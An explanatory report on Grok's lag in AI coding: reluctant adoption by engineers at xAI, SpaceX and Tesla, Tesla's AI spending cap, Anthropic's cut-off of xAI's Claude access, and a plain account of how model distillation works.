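# Grok's Lag in Coding and Its Reluctant Use Inside SpaceX and xAI

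## What are Grok, xAI and Cursor, and why do AI coding tools matter?

Grok is a family of AI models and also the chatbot that runs on them. Elon Musk founded xAI, the company that makes Grok, in 2023, and it has belonged to SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, since February 2026. Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August 2026, is a program for writing code with the help of AI models. Grok reached a large audience through the social network X, but programmers were slow to choose it for their work. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok and that some xAI staff coded with Claude, a model made by its rival Anthropic.

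### Who owns what

Musk started xAI on 9 March 2023 with eleven AI researchers, several from Google DeepMind, according to Quartz. The first Grok model came out that November. In March 2025 xAI took over X, formerly Twitter, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, paying entirely in shares. The second deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal, so neither price was negotiated between independent parties. By mid-March nine of the eleven co-founders had left, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*.

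The AI business has changed its name twice since the merger. It first became SpaceXAI. Then, on 4 October 2026, Musk agreed to an X user's suggestion to rename it SpaceXSI, after President Trump pushed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company was using the new name on its website by 22 October, in SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026). For simplicity, this report uses the oldest name, xAI.

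SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 12 June 2026, according to KSL's *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*. Before the listing, it had to publish figures about xAI that a private company could have kept to itself, and these appear in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for investors. The part of SpaceX that holds Grok, X and the AI data centres had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. In the first three months of 2026, it spent $7.7 billion on capital projects, more than three times as much as the rocket and satellite businesses together. By the end of March, about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features, out of some 550 million monthly users of Grok and X combined.

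Cursor is a code editor, the program in which a developer types, searches and runs code. Its maker, Anysphere, is a San Francisco startup that began outside Musk's companies. Early versions of Cursor completed the next few lines of code; later ones took on whole tasks. Developers chose it partly because it felt neutral between different companies' models, according to Ehsan (2026) in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. They could switch between Claude and an OpenAI model without changing editors. Customers included Stripe, Adobe and Nvidia, and business sales were reportedly running at about $2.6 billion a year when SpaceX agreed to buy the company, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*. SpaceX secured an option to buy in April 2026, used it in June and completed the purchase on 14 August, the day Cursor (2026) announced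 it.

The name "Grok Build" now refers to two products. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build on 30 November 2026. But xAI already had a coding tool with that name, launched in May 2026, which runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. So far, users of the renamed editor can still choose between models. OpenAI announced in August that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, but then struck a new deal to keep them there, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

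### The model and the tool around it

Cursor could offer several companies' models because the model and the tool are separate pieces of software. A large language model such as Grok takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a longer one.

Companies make these models in two stages. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text and code through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that material well. In post-training, they train it further for particular tasks and behaviour, such as following instructions or asking for a file. A common method for coding is to have the model attempt many programming problems, test each attempt, and adjust the parameters to make successful kinds of attempts more likely. A model can therefore gain broad knowledge of code in pre-training but still be poor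 at long programming jobs if its makers have put less work into post-training.

The finished model only produces text, so it can't open a file or run a program by itself. Software called a harness does those things. It gives the model instructions, selects which parts of the project to show it, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and returns the results. A model in a harness that keeps working until a job is done is called a coding agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the best-known examples. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, SpaceXAI describes the terminal version of Grok Build as its "coding agent harness".

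The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, for instance if one shows it the wrong files. This makes complaints about a coding tool hard to interpret, since the fault may lie with the model or the harness. Adoption figures are also hard to interpret, because someone who "uses Cursor" may be running Claude all day. The terminal version of Grok Build now accepts models from Anthropic and Google too, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). When SpaceX renamed Cursor in November, it also switched the terminal tool to Cursor's harness. Perhaps it thought Cursor's was better, or simply didn't want to maintain two.

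### How an agent fixes a bug

Suppose an online shop lists orders three to a page, and a customer with ten orders can't find the tenth. A developer types that complaint into a coding agent.

1. **Reading the code.** The harness passes the complaint to the model, along with a list of actions the model may request. The model requests a search for the word "page". The harness runs the search and returns the matches, among them the line `pages = total // size`. The double slash divides and throws away the remainder, so ten orders at three to a page give three pages, with room for only nine orders.
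2. **Proposing an edit.** The model writes a replacement, `pages = total // size + 1`, and the harness saves it to the file. Ten orders now give four pages.
3. **Running the tests.** The harness runs the project's tests, small programs that compare the code's results with the right answers. One of them requires nine orders to fill exactly three pages. The new line gives four, the last one empty, so the test fails and the harness sends the error message back to the model.
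4. **Correcting the edit.** With the error message in front of it, the model writes `pages = (total + size - 1) // size`. Ten orders give 12 // 3, which is four, and nine give 11 // 3, which is three. The tests pass, and the agent shows the developer the changed line.

The first edit fixed the customer's complaint, and a hurried reviewer would have approved it. Only a test exposed the mistake, and in a project with few tests an agent has much less evidence of whether its edits are correct.

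Real jobs can run to hundreds of such steps, so small differences between models compound. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such jobs, while one that is right 98% of the time will finish about 13%. Agents catch some of their own mistakes, so these completion rates are too low, but the calculation helps explain why a model that looks only slightly weaker on short questions can feel much worse to an engineer who gives it an afternoon's work.

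### What a task costs and what a benchmark measures

AI companies usually charge developers by the token, with a higher price for the model's output than for its input. Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.1 were $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. An agent uses a lot of input because the harness sends the model the conversation so far at every step. If the repair above took 60,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens in all, it would cost 75 cents at those prices (60 cents for input and 15 cents for output), before any discount for repeated text. A rival model priced at half as much per token would cost about $1.13 for the same repair if it needed three times as many tokens.

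Cost per task is therefore a better guide than the price list, and companies have begun to advertise it. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). SpaceX argued in its prospectus that the cost of a token depends on the model, computing hardware and energy. It said it expected an advantage in hardware and energy, but did not claim one for the model.

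Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare quality. A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks, often real bugs from public projects, with tests that check whether each attempt succeeded. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. It applies to a model in a particular harness and covers only what tests can check, which excludes whether the code is clear or a colleague could maintain it. The score can also be misleading because of contamination, which happens when the tasks or their solutions have leaked into the training data. A model may then reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out.

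A model that scores well on one kind of benchmark may not score well on another. SpaceX's prospectus called Grok's scientific reasoning "frontier-level" based on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions that experts wrote and checked. Answering exam questions is a different skill from finding the faulty line in somebody else's code, so a model can be strong at the first while its users complain about the second.

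### Why coding became the contest that mattered

Businesses had shown that they would pay for AI coding tools. Claude Code passed a revenue run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026 (a run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year), and the analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called it the biggest catalyst of Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* of 26 October 2026 reported 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000, according to Rijo. Business users who didn't code brought in an average of less than $75 a month each.

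The best-known estimate of market share comes from Menlo Ventures, which surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies in November 2025. It put Anthropic at 54% of the coding category and 40% of all business spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023. This estimate calls for more caution because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, as AllMind points out, and the survey is now a year old. Quiroz-Gutierrez cited an estimate of $7.65 billion for the whole coding tools market in 2025, growing to $22.2 billion by 2030. The 2030 figure looks low, since Claude Code and Cursor alone were bringing in about $5 billion a year by the middle of 2026.

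Cursor's reported $2.6 billion in business sales equalled about four fifths of the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's entire AI segment, including X. In May 2026 Anthropic, a competitor, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity in the segment's data centres, with a lower rate at the start. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A full year at the $1.25 billion rate would bring in more than four times the segment's 2025 revenue.

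Coding tools also produce data for training better models. In the bug example, a model can learn from the failed test and the corrected line, and the test provides a way to check the answer, which ordinary chatbot conversations rarely do. SpaceX gave this as a reason for working with Cursor. It wrote that coding with AI yields "context-rich, verifiable data", and it hoped to learn from developers' prompts, revisions and software design decisions, among other things. A company whose coding tool has few users gets little of this data, which makes it harder to improve the tool enough to attract more users, unless the company can buy the data or generate its own.

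Finally, coding tools matter for the AI companies' own research. Building a model largely means writing software to prepare data, run experiments and find out why a training run failed. Better coding agents should speed up that work and so bring the next model sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read this "closing the loop" as Anthropic's core business plan, and noted the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic was selling shares at the time, so it had an incentive to make its strongest product sound decisive. Still, if the claim is even partly right, a company that lags in coding will make slower progress on everything else. In the meantime, it can pay to use a rival's better coding model, but only as long as the rival is willing to sell access.

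## Did engineers at Musk's companies avoid Grok, and how good is the evidence?

There is fairly good evidence that some of xAI's own staff were coding with a rival's model in the spring of 2026, and that some engineers at SpaceX and at Tesla, Musk's car company, preferred rival tools. The evidence that most engineers at any of the three companies avoided Grok is much weaker. Nearly all of it comes from two news stories with anonymous sources, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (April 2026) and The Information's *Tesla Caps Employee AI Spend at $200 per Week After Adoption Push* (July 2026). Other outlets repeated both stories, often in stronger words, so the many articles rest on far fewer witnesses.

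### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg published its story on 22 April, the day after SpaceX announced its option to buy Cursor. It made two claims about staff:

- "Some" SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work, because it was less effective than rival tools.
- "Certain" xAI staffers had been coding with alternatives such as Claude instead of Grok.

The SpaceX claim is mild. Engineers who are slow to adopt a tool may still end up using it, and "technical work" at a rocket company covers much more than writing software. Among thousands of engineers, some will be slow to adopt anything new. The claim matters mainly because of the reason given, that rival tools worked better. But that is the sources' opinion, and the opening of the story cites no test.

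The xAI claim is more striking, because these people worked for the company that makes Grok. The phrase "instead of Grok" suggests that they were using Claude to get their work done, not just comparing it with their own model, as AI companies routinely do with competitors' models. The free part of the article has no head counts or usage data, so it is unclear how many staff did this, how often, or for which tasks.

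The sources are unnamed too. Bloomberg attributed the SpaceX claim to "people familiar with the matter" and the xAI claim to "some of the people". Taken literally, that means at least two sources for xAI and at least three in all. Someone familiar with the matter could be an engineer describing a whole team's habits, a manager, or a former employee with a grudge. xAI had many former employees by then, including most of its founders.

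No authorised reprint of the full story seems to exist. The closest substitute is FX Leaders' *Elon Musk Places $60 Billion Bet on AI Coding Startup Cursor*, a close paraphrase that continues past the story's free paragraphs. It adds that xAI had been pitching Grok to Wall Street firms and US government agencies and promoting it for internal business. It gives no figures on staff use either.

Neither SpaceX nor xAI seems to have responded publicly to the story. Their silence is weak evidence, since SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and companies usually keep quiet before doing so. Anthropic's cut-off of xAI corroborates the story better, because it suggests that people at xAI were using Claude.

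So both of Bloomberg's claims are probably true, partly because they claim so little.

### How the story grew

FX Leaders made small changes to the story that affect its meaning. It called engineers "reluctant" where the original had said they were "slow to adopt" Grok, and it said the tool was not as "efficient" where the original had said "effective". In AI, efficiency often means how many tokens a model uses or how much a task costs, so an efficient model can still write bad code. Later in the year, Musk's main argument for Grok was its low cost.

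By late August the claim had become much stronger. Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* cited Bloomberg for the statement that "not even xAI staffers who liked to vibe code used it" (vibe coding means describing a program to an AI model and letting it write the code). The article added that they "frequently" used Claude, and called this perhaps the clearest internal evidence that something was deeply wrong with Grok. A single xAI engineer who coded happily with Grok would disprove Gizmodo's version but not Bloomberg's. Bloomberg's opening paragraphs support neither the "not even" nor the "frequently".

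The claim about Tesla also grew stronger as it was repeated, within about a week. Electrek's *Tesla caps employee AI spending at $200/week except for Grok* cited four people who had told The Information that Tesla staff had not taken to Grok and that "many" of them were using Claude. Electrek's next article, *Musk tells Tesla staff to switch to Grok*, cited four people, presumably the same ones, as saying that Tesla engineers "broadly prefer" Claude for day-to-day development. That wording suggests most of the engineers, while "many" could mean a fifth of them.

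### Tesla's engineers had a choice

The Tesla evidence is still better than Bloomberg's because it includes some detail about the conditions in which engineers chose their tools. In the first half of 2026, Tesla's management tried to bring scattered AI use into one companywide system. It set up an internal platform, Bottle Rocket, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Tesla caps employee AI spending at $200 per week*. That spring, Tesla began restricting access to models outside the platform on company laptops and networks.

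After xAI began working with Cursor in April, Musk emailed all Tesla staff to encourage them to try Composer, Cursor's own coding model, Electrek reported. Tesla engineers tested unreleased versions of Grok and Composer and gave feedback in discussions led by Andrew Milich, a product lead at xAI, but many of them still used Claude.

This is close to an ideal test of which model engineers preferred, because they could choose between rival models on one platform without paying for any of them. The chief executive was known to favour Grok, and that pressure should have raised its share of use, so a preference for Claude is stronger evidence here than it would be at a neutral company.

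This evidence has some problems. Some Tesla teams encouraged adoption with dashboards that ranked employees by how many tokens they used, so a model that uses more tokens would improve an employee's rank. Four people can have observed only a small part of Tesla's engineering staff. They gave their accounts before xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, so their verdict applies to older versions of Grok and perhaps to early test versions of the new one.

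### The cap and the memo

In June, Tesla told employees that it would limit their AI spending to $200 a week from 6 July. Anyone who wanted to spend more would need approval. Two people told The Information that software engineers had often used thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a week in the preceding months. They also said that the tally left out beta (test) versions of xAI's products.

On Friday 10 July, two days after the release of Grok 4.5, Musk sent Tesla staff a memo. He told them to switch to Grok "when possible", citing the new model's lower token costs, and asked engineers to email him feedback directly, according to Electrek. The next day he described the request more gently, writing on X that he had only asked Tesla and SpaceX to see whether Grok 4.5 solved their tasks, "not use it no matter what!", and that they should keep using other models that outperformed it. Basenor's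 *Grok 4.5 Explained* (2026), a blog post by a retailer of Tesla accessories, quotes his X message in full.

The two versions don't quite match. An instruction to switch when possible makes Grok the default, so an engineer who stays with Claude needs a reason, while an invitation to try Grok leaves the default unchanged. It is hard to tell which description is fairer without the full memo. Electrek called the memo a mandate, which is stronger than "when possible." But few employees will treat a request from Musk as just a suggestion, particularly when he has asked them to write to him about how it went.

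It is also unclear which versions of Grok were exempt from the cap. Electrek wrote that the cap applied to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not to Grok. According to the earlier report, only beta versions were exempt, and Grok 4.5 was no longer in beta when Musk sent his memo. Tesla may have extended the exemption to the finished model, or Electrek may have left out the limit to beta versions.

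### What $200 a week buys

Electrek cited a leaderboard covering several kinds of work, on which Grok 4.5 cost about $0.13 per task and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $1.57. At those rates, $200 spread over five working days pays for about 25 tasks a day with Fable 5 (127 in total) and more than 300 a day with Grok 4.5 (1,538 in total).

The leaderboard's tasks must be much smaller than the jobs Tesla's engineers were running, so the new allowance would not have covered 25 of those jobs a day. At $1.57 per task, an engineer who spent $2,000 a week would have completed about 1,270 tasks, or one every two minutes through an eight-hour day. It's more likely that the engineers ran fewer, bigger jobs, perhaps with several agents running at once. If the $2,000 covered 50 jobs, each job cost $40, and the new allowance would cover five of them a week. The cap was therefore a severe restriction for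 heavy users.

The cap changes what usage figures can show. Before July, engineers at Tesla could pick whichever model seemed best, since all of them were free to the engineers. Under the cap, each job given to Claude counted against a scarce allowance, from which some versions of Grok were exempt.

Suppose an engineer has 300 leaderboard-sized tasks a week and thinks Claude is better at all of them. Before the cap, all 300 go to Claude. Under the cap, 127 go to Claude and the other 173 go to Grok, unless a manager approves more Claude use. Grok's share rises from zero to 58%, and Tesla could truthfully report that most of this engineer's AI work ran on Grok, even though the engineer still thinks Claude is better at every task.

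Success rates would also be misleading. An engineer with a limited supply of Claude will probably save it for the hardest tasks and give Grok the easy ones. Grok might then complete a larger share of its tasks than Claude, despite being the weaker model.

The number of requests to exceed the cap would be more informative, since each request takes some effort and has to go through a manager. If engineers kept asking for more Claude usage while Grok was freely available, that would be stronger evidence of a preference than anything from before July. Tesla hasn't published that number.

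### Cost control or self-dealing?

The ordinary explanation for the cap is that AI bills had grown too high. Uber, which has no large language model of its own to favour, limited employees to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool after overrunning its AI budget, as an Uber spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). That is about $346 a week per tool, so Tesla's limit was tighter, but not drastically. Meta, Amazon and Walmart also introduced caps or nudged staff towards cheaper models, according to Electrek.

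There is also a cost argument for Musk's memo. He conceded on X that Fable was "definitely better" than Grok 4.5, but added that most tasks don't need a model that good. This is sensible up to a point, since renaming a variable doesn't require the best model and a twelvefold price difference adds up across thousands of engineers.

The objection is that this is self-dealing, meaning that Musk is steering the business of a company he runs towards another in which he has a stake. Tesla has its own shareholders, and Electrek argued that its engineers shouldn't have their tools capped and then be pushed onto a worse product because their chief executive owns its maker. The article added that Tesla could run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own hardware if the aim were to save money.

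Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI early in 2026, so its shareholders would gain a little from xAI's success. But that investment was less than 1% of the $250 billion at which SpaceX valued xAI in the merger, so Tesla would get back less than a cent of each dollar it wasted on Grok.

Controlling costs is a good explanation for Tesla's cap but a poor one for exempting Grok from it. Uber applied the same limit to each tool. If Tesla had counted Grok at its real price, Grok would still have been about twelve times cheaper per task than Fable 5, so engineers watching their allowance would have had good reason to use it without an exemption. One innocent explanation is that xAI may have supplied the test versions for free, leaving Tesla with no spending to count, but none of the reports says whether it did.

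Worse answers can also use up the savings by taking more of an engineer's time. Grok saves $1.44 on a leaderboard task. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour (an assumed and probably low figure), Tesla saves money only if Grok adds less than 52 seconds of the engineer's time per task. For a $40 job with the same price ratio, the limit is about 22 minutes. An engineer could easily spend longer than that untangling a failed job by hand, while Grok might add no time to routine work. This favours letting engineers decide task by task, as Musk said on 11 July he wanted.

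The self-dealing objection applies only to Tesla. SpaceX and xAI have been one company since February 2026, so when SpaceX asks its rocket engineers to use Grok, the money stays with the same shareholders.

### What a preference for Claude can prove

Engineers' habits are useful evidence about a model because they come from real work. An engineer who uses a coding agent for weeks on a large private codebase learns things that a benchmark misses, such as whether the code is easy to maintain. Contamination is also less of a worry with private code. Musk's employees also had some incentive to speak well of Grok, or at least to keep quiet about their doubts.

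But a preference for Claude reflects both the model and the coding tool built around it, and in April the tool may have mattered a great deal. Anthropic had sold Claude Code for some time, whereas xAI didn't launch its terminal agent, Grok Build, until May. An xAI engineer who chose Claude that spring may have been choosing a finished product over a model with no comparable tool. Lacking such a tool would still be a failure on xAI's part, but probably one quicker to fix than a weak model.

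Habit also plays a part. Someone who has spent six months learning to instruct Claude will be slower with Grok at first, even if the two are equally good.

Preferences also differ by task, and some evidence favours Grok. In December 2025 Musk called Claude Opus 4.5 "outstanding" but claimed that Grok did better on logic not covered in Opus's pre-training. He said Tesla's chip design team preferred Grok even after he had asked it to test Opus, according to LatestLY's *‘Claude Opus 4.5 Is Outstanding’* (2025). A specialised team could plausibly rank models differently from programmers who work on ordinary software. But Musk was promoting Grok and reporting what his own employees had told him, so his account of the chip designers' preference is no better as evidence than Bloomberg's unnamed sources on the engineers, and probably worse.

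Musk's account of the Grok 4.5 trial is also compatible with everything The Information's sources said. He announced in late June that the model had entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, and he cited positive feedback when he widened access in July, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*. Basenor quoted him as saying that engineers at both companies found it "genuinely useful", but they could find it useful and still turn to another tool first.

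Users outside Musk's companies are a helpful check because they don't work for Grok's owner or have a grievance against him. The Pentagon has a $200 million deal with xAI, but a source there told Reuters that many staffers preferred competitors' tools to Grok. The Standard's *Grok falls flat in Washington undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* cites the source as saying that staff at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used Google's Gemini for engineering analysis and preferred Claude for coding, writing and research. They also used OpenAI's models, but generally not Grok, the source said. This account fits the reports from Musk's companies and puts Grok behind three rivals rather than one, but it comes from a single anonymous source.

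### Google's engineers used Claude too

If staff at other AI companies also used Claude, the reports about xAI are weaker evidence about Grok in particular. Google is the best-documented case. In the same week as its story about Musk's employees, Bloomberg reported that some Google DeepMind teams used Claude Code, including teams working on Google's own Gemini model. The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a reprint of that report, attributes this to three former employees. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*, some Google engineers preferred Claude Code, and others were struggling to adopt AI coding at all.

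The Google report is, if anything, more specific than the xAI report, since it describes the teams and gives the number of sources. It's also more surprising, because Google had barred most employees, for security reasons, from using Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Engineers who wanted an exception had to show a business case.

Google had already disputed a related claim, made in a widely shared post earlier in April, that its engineers had fallen far behind in using AI. A reply on Google's behalf, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) recorded, stated that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used coding agents every week. xAI seems to have published no comparable figure. Google's figure shows that its engineers used agents, mostly Google's own judging by the reply, but not that they preferred them, because engineers at a company that bans the alternatives will use the company's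 own tool even if they dislike it. Tesla's usage figures after July would have the same flaw to a lesser degree.

Like Musk, Google's leaders pressed their staff to use the company's own AI. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, required every engineer working on Gemini to use internal agents for complex, multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*. That rule was stricter than Musk's "when possible". Such rules are reasonable because engineers who use their own company's product find its faults quickly, and their corrections can help train the next version. When xAI's engineers code with Claude, xAI loses that help from the people best placed to give it.

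Engineers can prefer Claude even when their own company's model is respectable. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked above Grok 4.5 on the leaderboard that Electrek cited, yet some of the people building Gemini at Google still used Claude Code. The reports from xAI and Tesla are good evidence that Claude was ahead of Grok for coding, but only tests of the models can show how far ahead.

### Since August 2026

No report since August seems to cover which models engineers at SpaceX and xAI use for their own coding. Plenty of news has covered Grok's general position. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reports that Musk told Cursor's staff in August that the AI unit had fallen behind its competitors. In November, the New York Times reported that he had told SpaceX staff much the same, according to *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Employees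 who hear this from the chief executive may feel freer to use other models, but neither account covers which models they used.

In October, Musk said that Grok Bot, an xAI product, would use Claude Opus 5.5, on the principle of "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome" (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). It would be odd for a company to sell a product that runs on Claude while forbidding its engineers to code with it, so xAI probably allows this. But that is a guess about policy, and it doesn't show which tools the engineers use.

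Two changes since the summer would make new reports harder to interpret. The first is Musk's plan, announced at a SpaceX staff meeting in August, to train Grok on the "sum total" of the company's information, including employees' work. SpaceX hasn't explained which data it will use (Hong, 2026, *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*). At Meta, about 1,600 employees signed a petition against a program that recorded their clicks and keystrokes to train AI. There are no reports of a similar protest at SpaceX, but engineers there might now avoid Grok to protect their privacy, even if it writes good code.

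The other change is the purchase of Cursor. A report that "everyone at xAI uses Grok Build" could now be true of the renamed editor even if Claude were writing most of the code. SpaceX could clear this up by publishing each model's share of its engineers' requests, which it presumably has to track to pay the other companies.

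## How did xAI come to rely on Claude, and how did its rivals respond?

xAI's engineers used Claude through Cursor, well before SpaceX bought the editor. Cursor offered several companies' models in one menu, and many people at xAI picked Anthropic's. Anthropic stopped this in January 2026. By then, according to a later report, xAI had also spent months training its own coding models on Claude's answers. OpenAI had a similar complaint about xAI, and in August it gave notice that it would withdraw its models from Cursor. Anthropic, by contrast, had agreed in May to rent computing power from SpaceX for more than a billion dollars a month, and it kept its models in Cursor.

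### The January cut-off

Kylie Robison of Core Memory broke the story, quoting a memo that xAI co-founder Tony Wu sent to staff on a Wednesday in early January. Wu wrote that many of them had probably noticed that Anthropic's models weren't responding in Cursor. VentureBeat reported that Wu, citing Cursor, called this "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors". He described it as both bad and good news because xAI would "get a hit on productivity", but the change "rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models", according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*.

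This memo is some of the best evidence of xAI's reliance on Claude. Wu was writing to colleagues at the time and had no reason to flatter Anthropic. He evidently knew about the use of Claude at xAI, assumed that many of his colleagues used it, and expected work to slow down without it. The parts of the memo that Robison published include no mention of losing OpenAI's or Google's models, no number of Claude users, and no estimate of the slowdown.

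Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". On a strict reading, that covers an xAI engineer who asks Claude to fix Grok's billing page as well as one who trains Grok on Claude's answers. VentureBeat's sources said the block enforced these terms and was separate from a crackdown the same week on outside tools that posed as Claude Code to get its lower subscription prices.

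Anthropic had cut off competitors before. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, it withdrew most of the Claude capacity it provided to Windsurf, another coding editor. OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf at the time, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The State of AI. Two months later Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access. OpenAI had been using Claude to benchmark its models and test safety responses, and an Anthropic spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff were also coding with it.

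So the policy was new to xAI's engineers but not to the industry. Anthropic probably didn't apply it to "all" major competitors, because some Google DeepMind teams were reportedly using Claude Code in April. Google may have received an exception because it is a large investor in Anthropic.

### Personal accounts and a go-between

In April, Bloomberg reported that some xAI staff coded with Claude, although Anthropic had cut the company off three months earlier. The Information's *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It*, by Grace Kay, offered a likely explanation in June. Six people involved with the work described a "cat-and-mouse game" in which xAI tried to use Anthropic's technology to develop its own products, even after the cut-off.

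According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which summarises the rest of Kay's article, xAI trained its coding model directly on Claude's outputs for months. After January, its engineers continued to do so through personal accounts and Blackbox AI, an intermediary service.

Both routes are hard to police. Anthropic can block a company's access in Cursor once it can identify that company's requests. But an engineer with a personal subscription looks much like any other programmer, and an intermediary can mix one customer's requests with those of others.

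It is less clear whether the engineers used this access to write ordinary code, collect more training data, or both. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing either, but collecting training data would do more to transfer Claude's abilities to Grok.

Kay's account is better sourced than Bloomberg's. It draws on six people who took part in the work, while Bloomberg's relies on a handful "familiar with the matter". Kay's sources are still anonymous, and some may have left xAI on bad terms. Neither the free opening of Kay's article nor The Decoder's summary includes a denial or any other reply from xAI. Both also leave out how much of Claude's output xAI collected and which versions of Grok it trained on that output, so nobody outside the company can tell how much Grok gained.

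### How distillation works

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The model that produces the outputs is the teacher and the one that learns from them is the student. The student is often smaller and cheaper to run, but it needn't be. To distil a coding agent, a company would do something like this:

1. It collects thousands of programming tasks, preferably ones with tests.
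2. It gives each task to the teacher and records the whole run, including the searches, edits, error messages and corrections.
3. It runs the tests and throws away the attempts that failed.
4. It trains the student to predict the text that the teacher wrote in the remaining runs, one token at a time.

In the last step, the training software looks up the probability the student gave to each token the teacher wrote, then adjusts the student's parameters to raise that probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability. In the online shop example, the correct line for the page count was `pages = (total + size - 1) // size`. Suppose the student, given the line up to `total +`, assigns `size` a probability of 20%. Its error on that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 80%, the error falls to about 0.22.

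Over millions of tokens, the student model learns the teacher model's working habits. Some are specific, such as rounding page counts up, and others are more general, such as running the tests before reporting that a job is finished.

A company that owns both the teacher and student models can train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. An outside customer usually gets only the finished text. If the teacher gave similar probabilities to two good ways of writing a line, the text shows only one of them, so a student trained on text alone needs more examples to learn the same thing.

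Distillation suits coding because much of a programmer's skill shows in the steps they take. A record of a good programmer looking for a bug includes the files they opened and the ideas they tested, and a student model can learn to imitate those steps. A large collection of successful runs would be a valuable shortcut for a company with plenty of computing power but weak post-training.

Some things are harder to pass from teacher to student. The student learns little about subjects that nobody asked the teacher about. AI companies often hide or shorten a model's intermediate reasoning, so the student can't imitate the missing text. A small student may also lack the capacity to do everything a large teacher can.

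Long jobs are also harder to learn from recorded runs. The runs show how the teacher worked through each task, including how it recovered from its own mistakes. Even a student that rarely errs will usually make a mistake somewhere in a job of 100 steps. If the teacher would never have made that mistake, the student has few examples of how to recover from it. The usual remedy is to let the student attempt tasks by itself and learn from the test results, so the company still has to do its own post-training.

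A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher on work that tests can check. Suppose the teacher solves 60% of a set of tasks on its first attempt, and the company records four attempts at each. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on about 97% of the tasks (1 − 0.4⁴), and the company could train the student on those correct solutions. In practice, a model tends to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly, so the gain is smaller.

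Distillation can plausibly help a company that is behind close much of the gap, but it is a poor way to take the lead. While xAI was training on one version of Claude, for example, Anthropic was building the next.

### Why AI companies forbid it

The main reason is that copying takes far fewer resources than the original work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages around 670 exchanges per account.

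The labs would have paid roughly $1.6 million for Claude's answers. This assumes that each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of output, for a total of 32 billion, at Claude Fable 5.1's output price of $50 per million. By comparison, SpaceX's AI segment spent $7.7 billion on capital projects in a single quarter. The $1.6 million excludes other costs of distillation, since the copying company also needs a capable model to start from and computers to train it on. But the copying company avoids paying for the research that the original model's maker had to fund to make the answers good.

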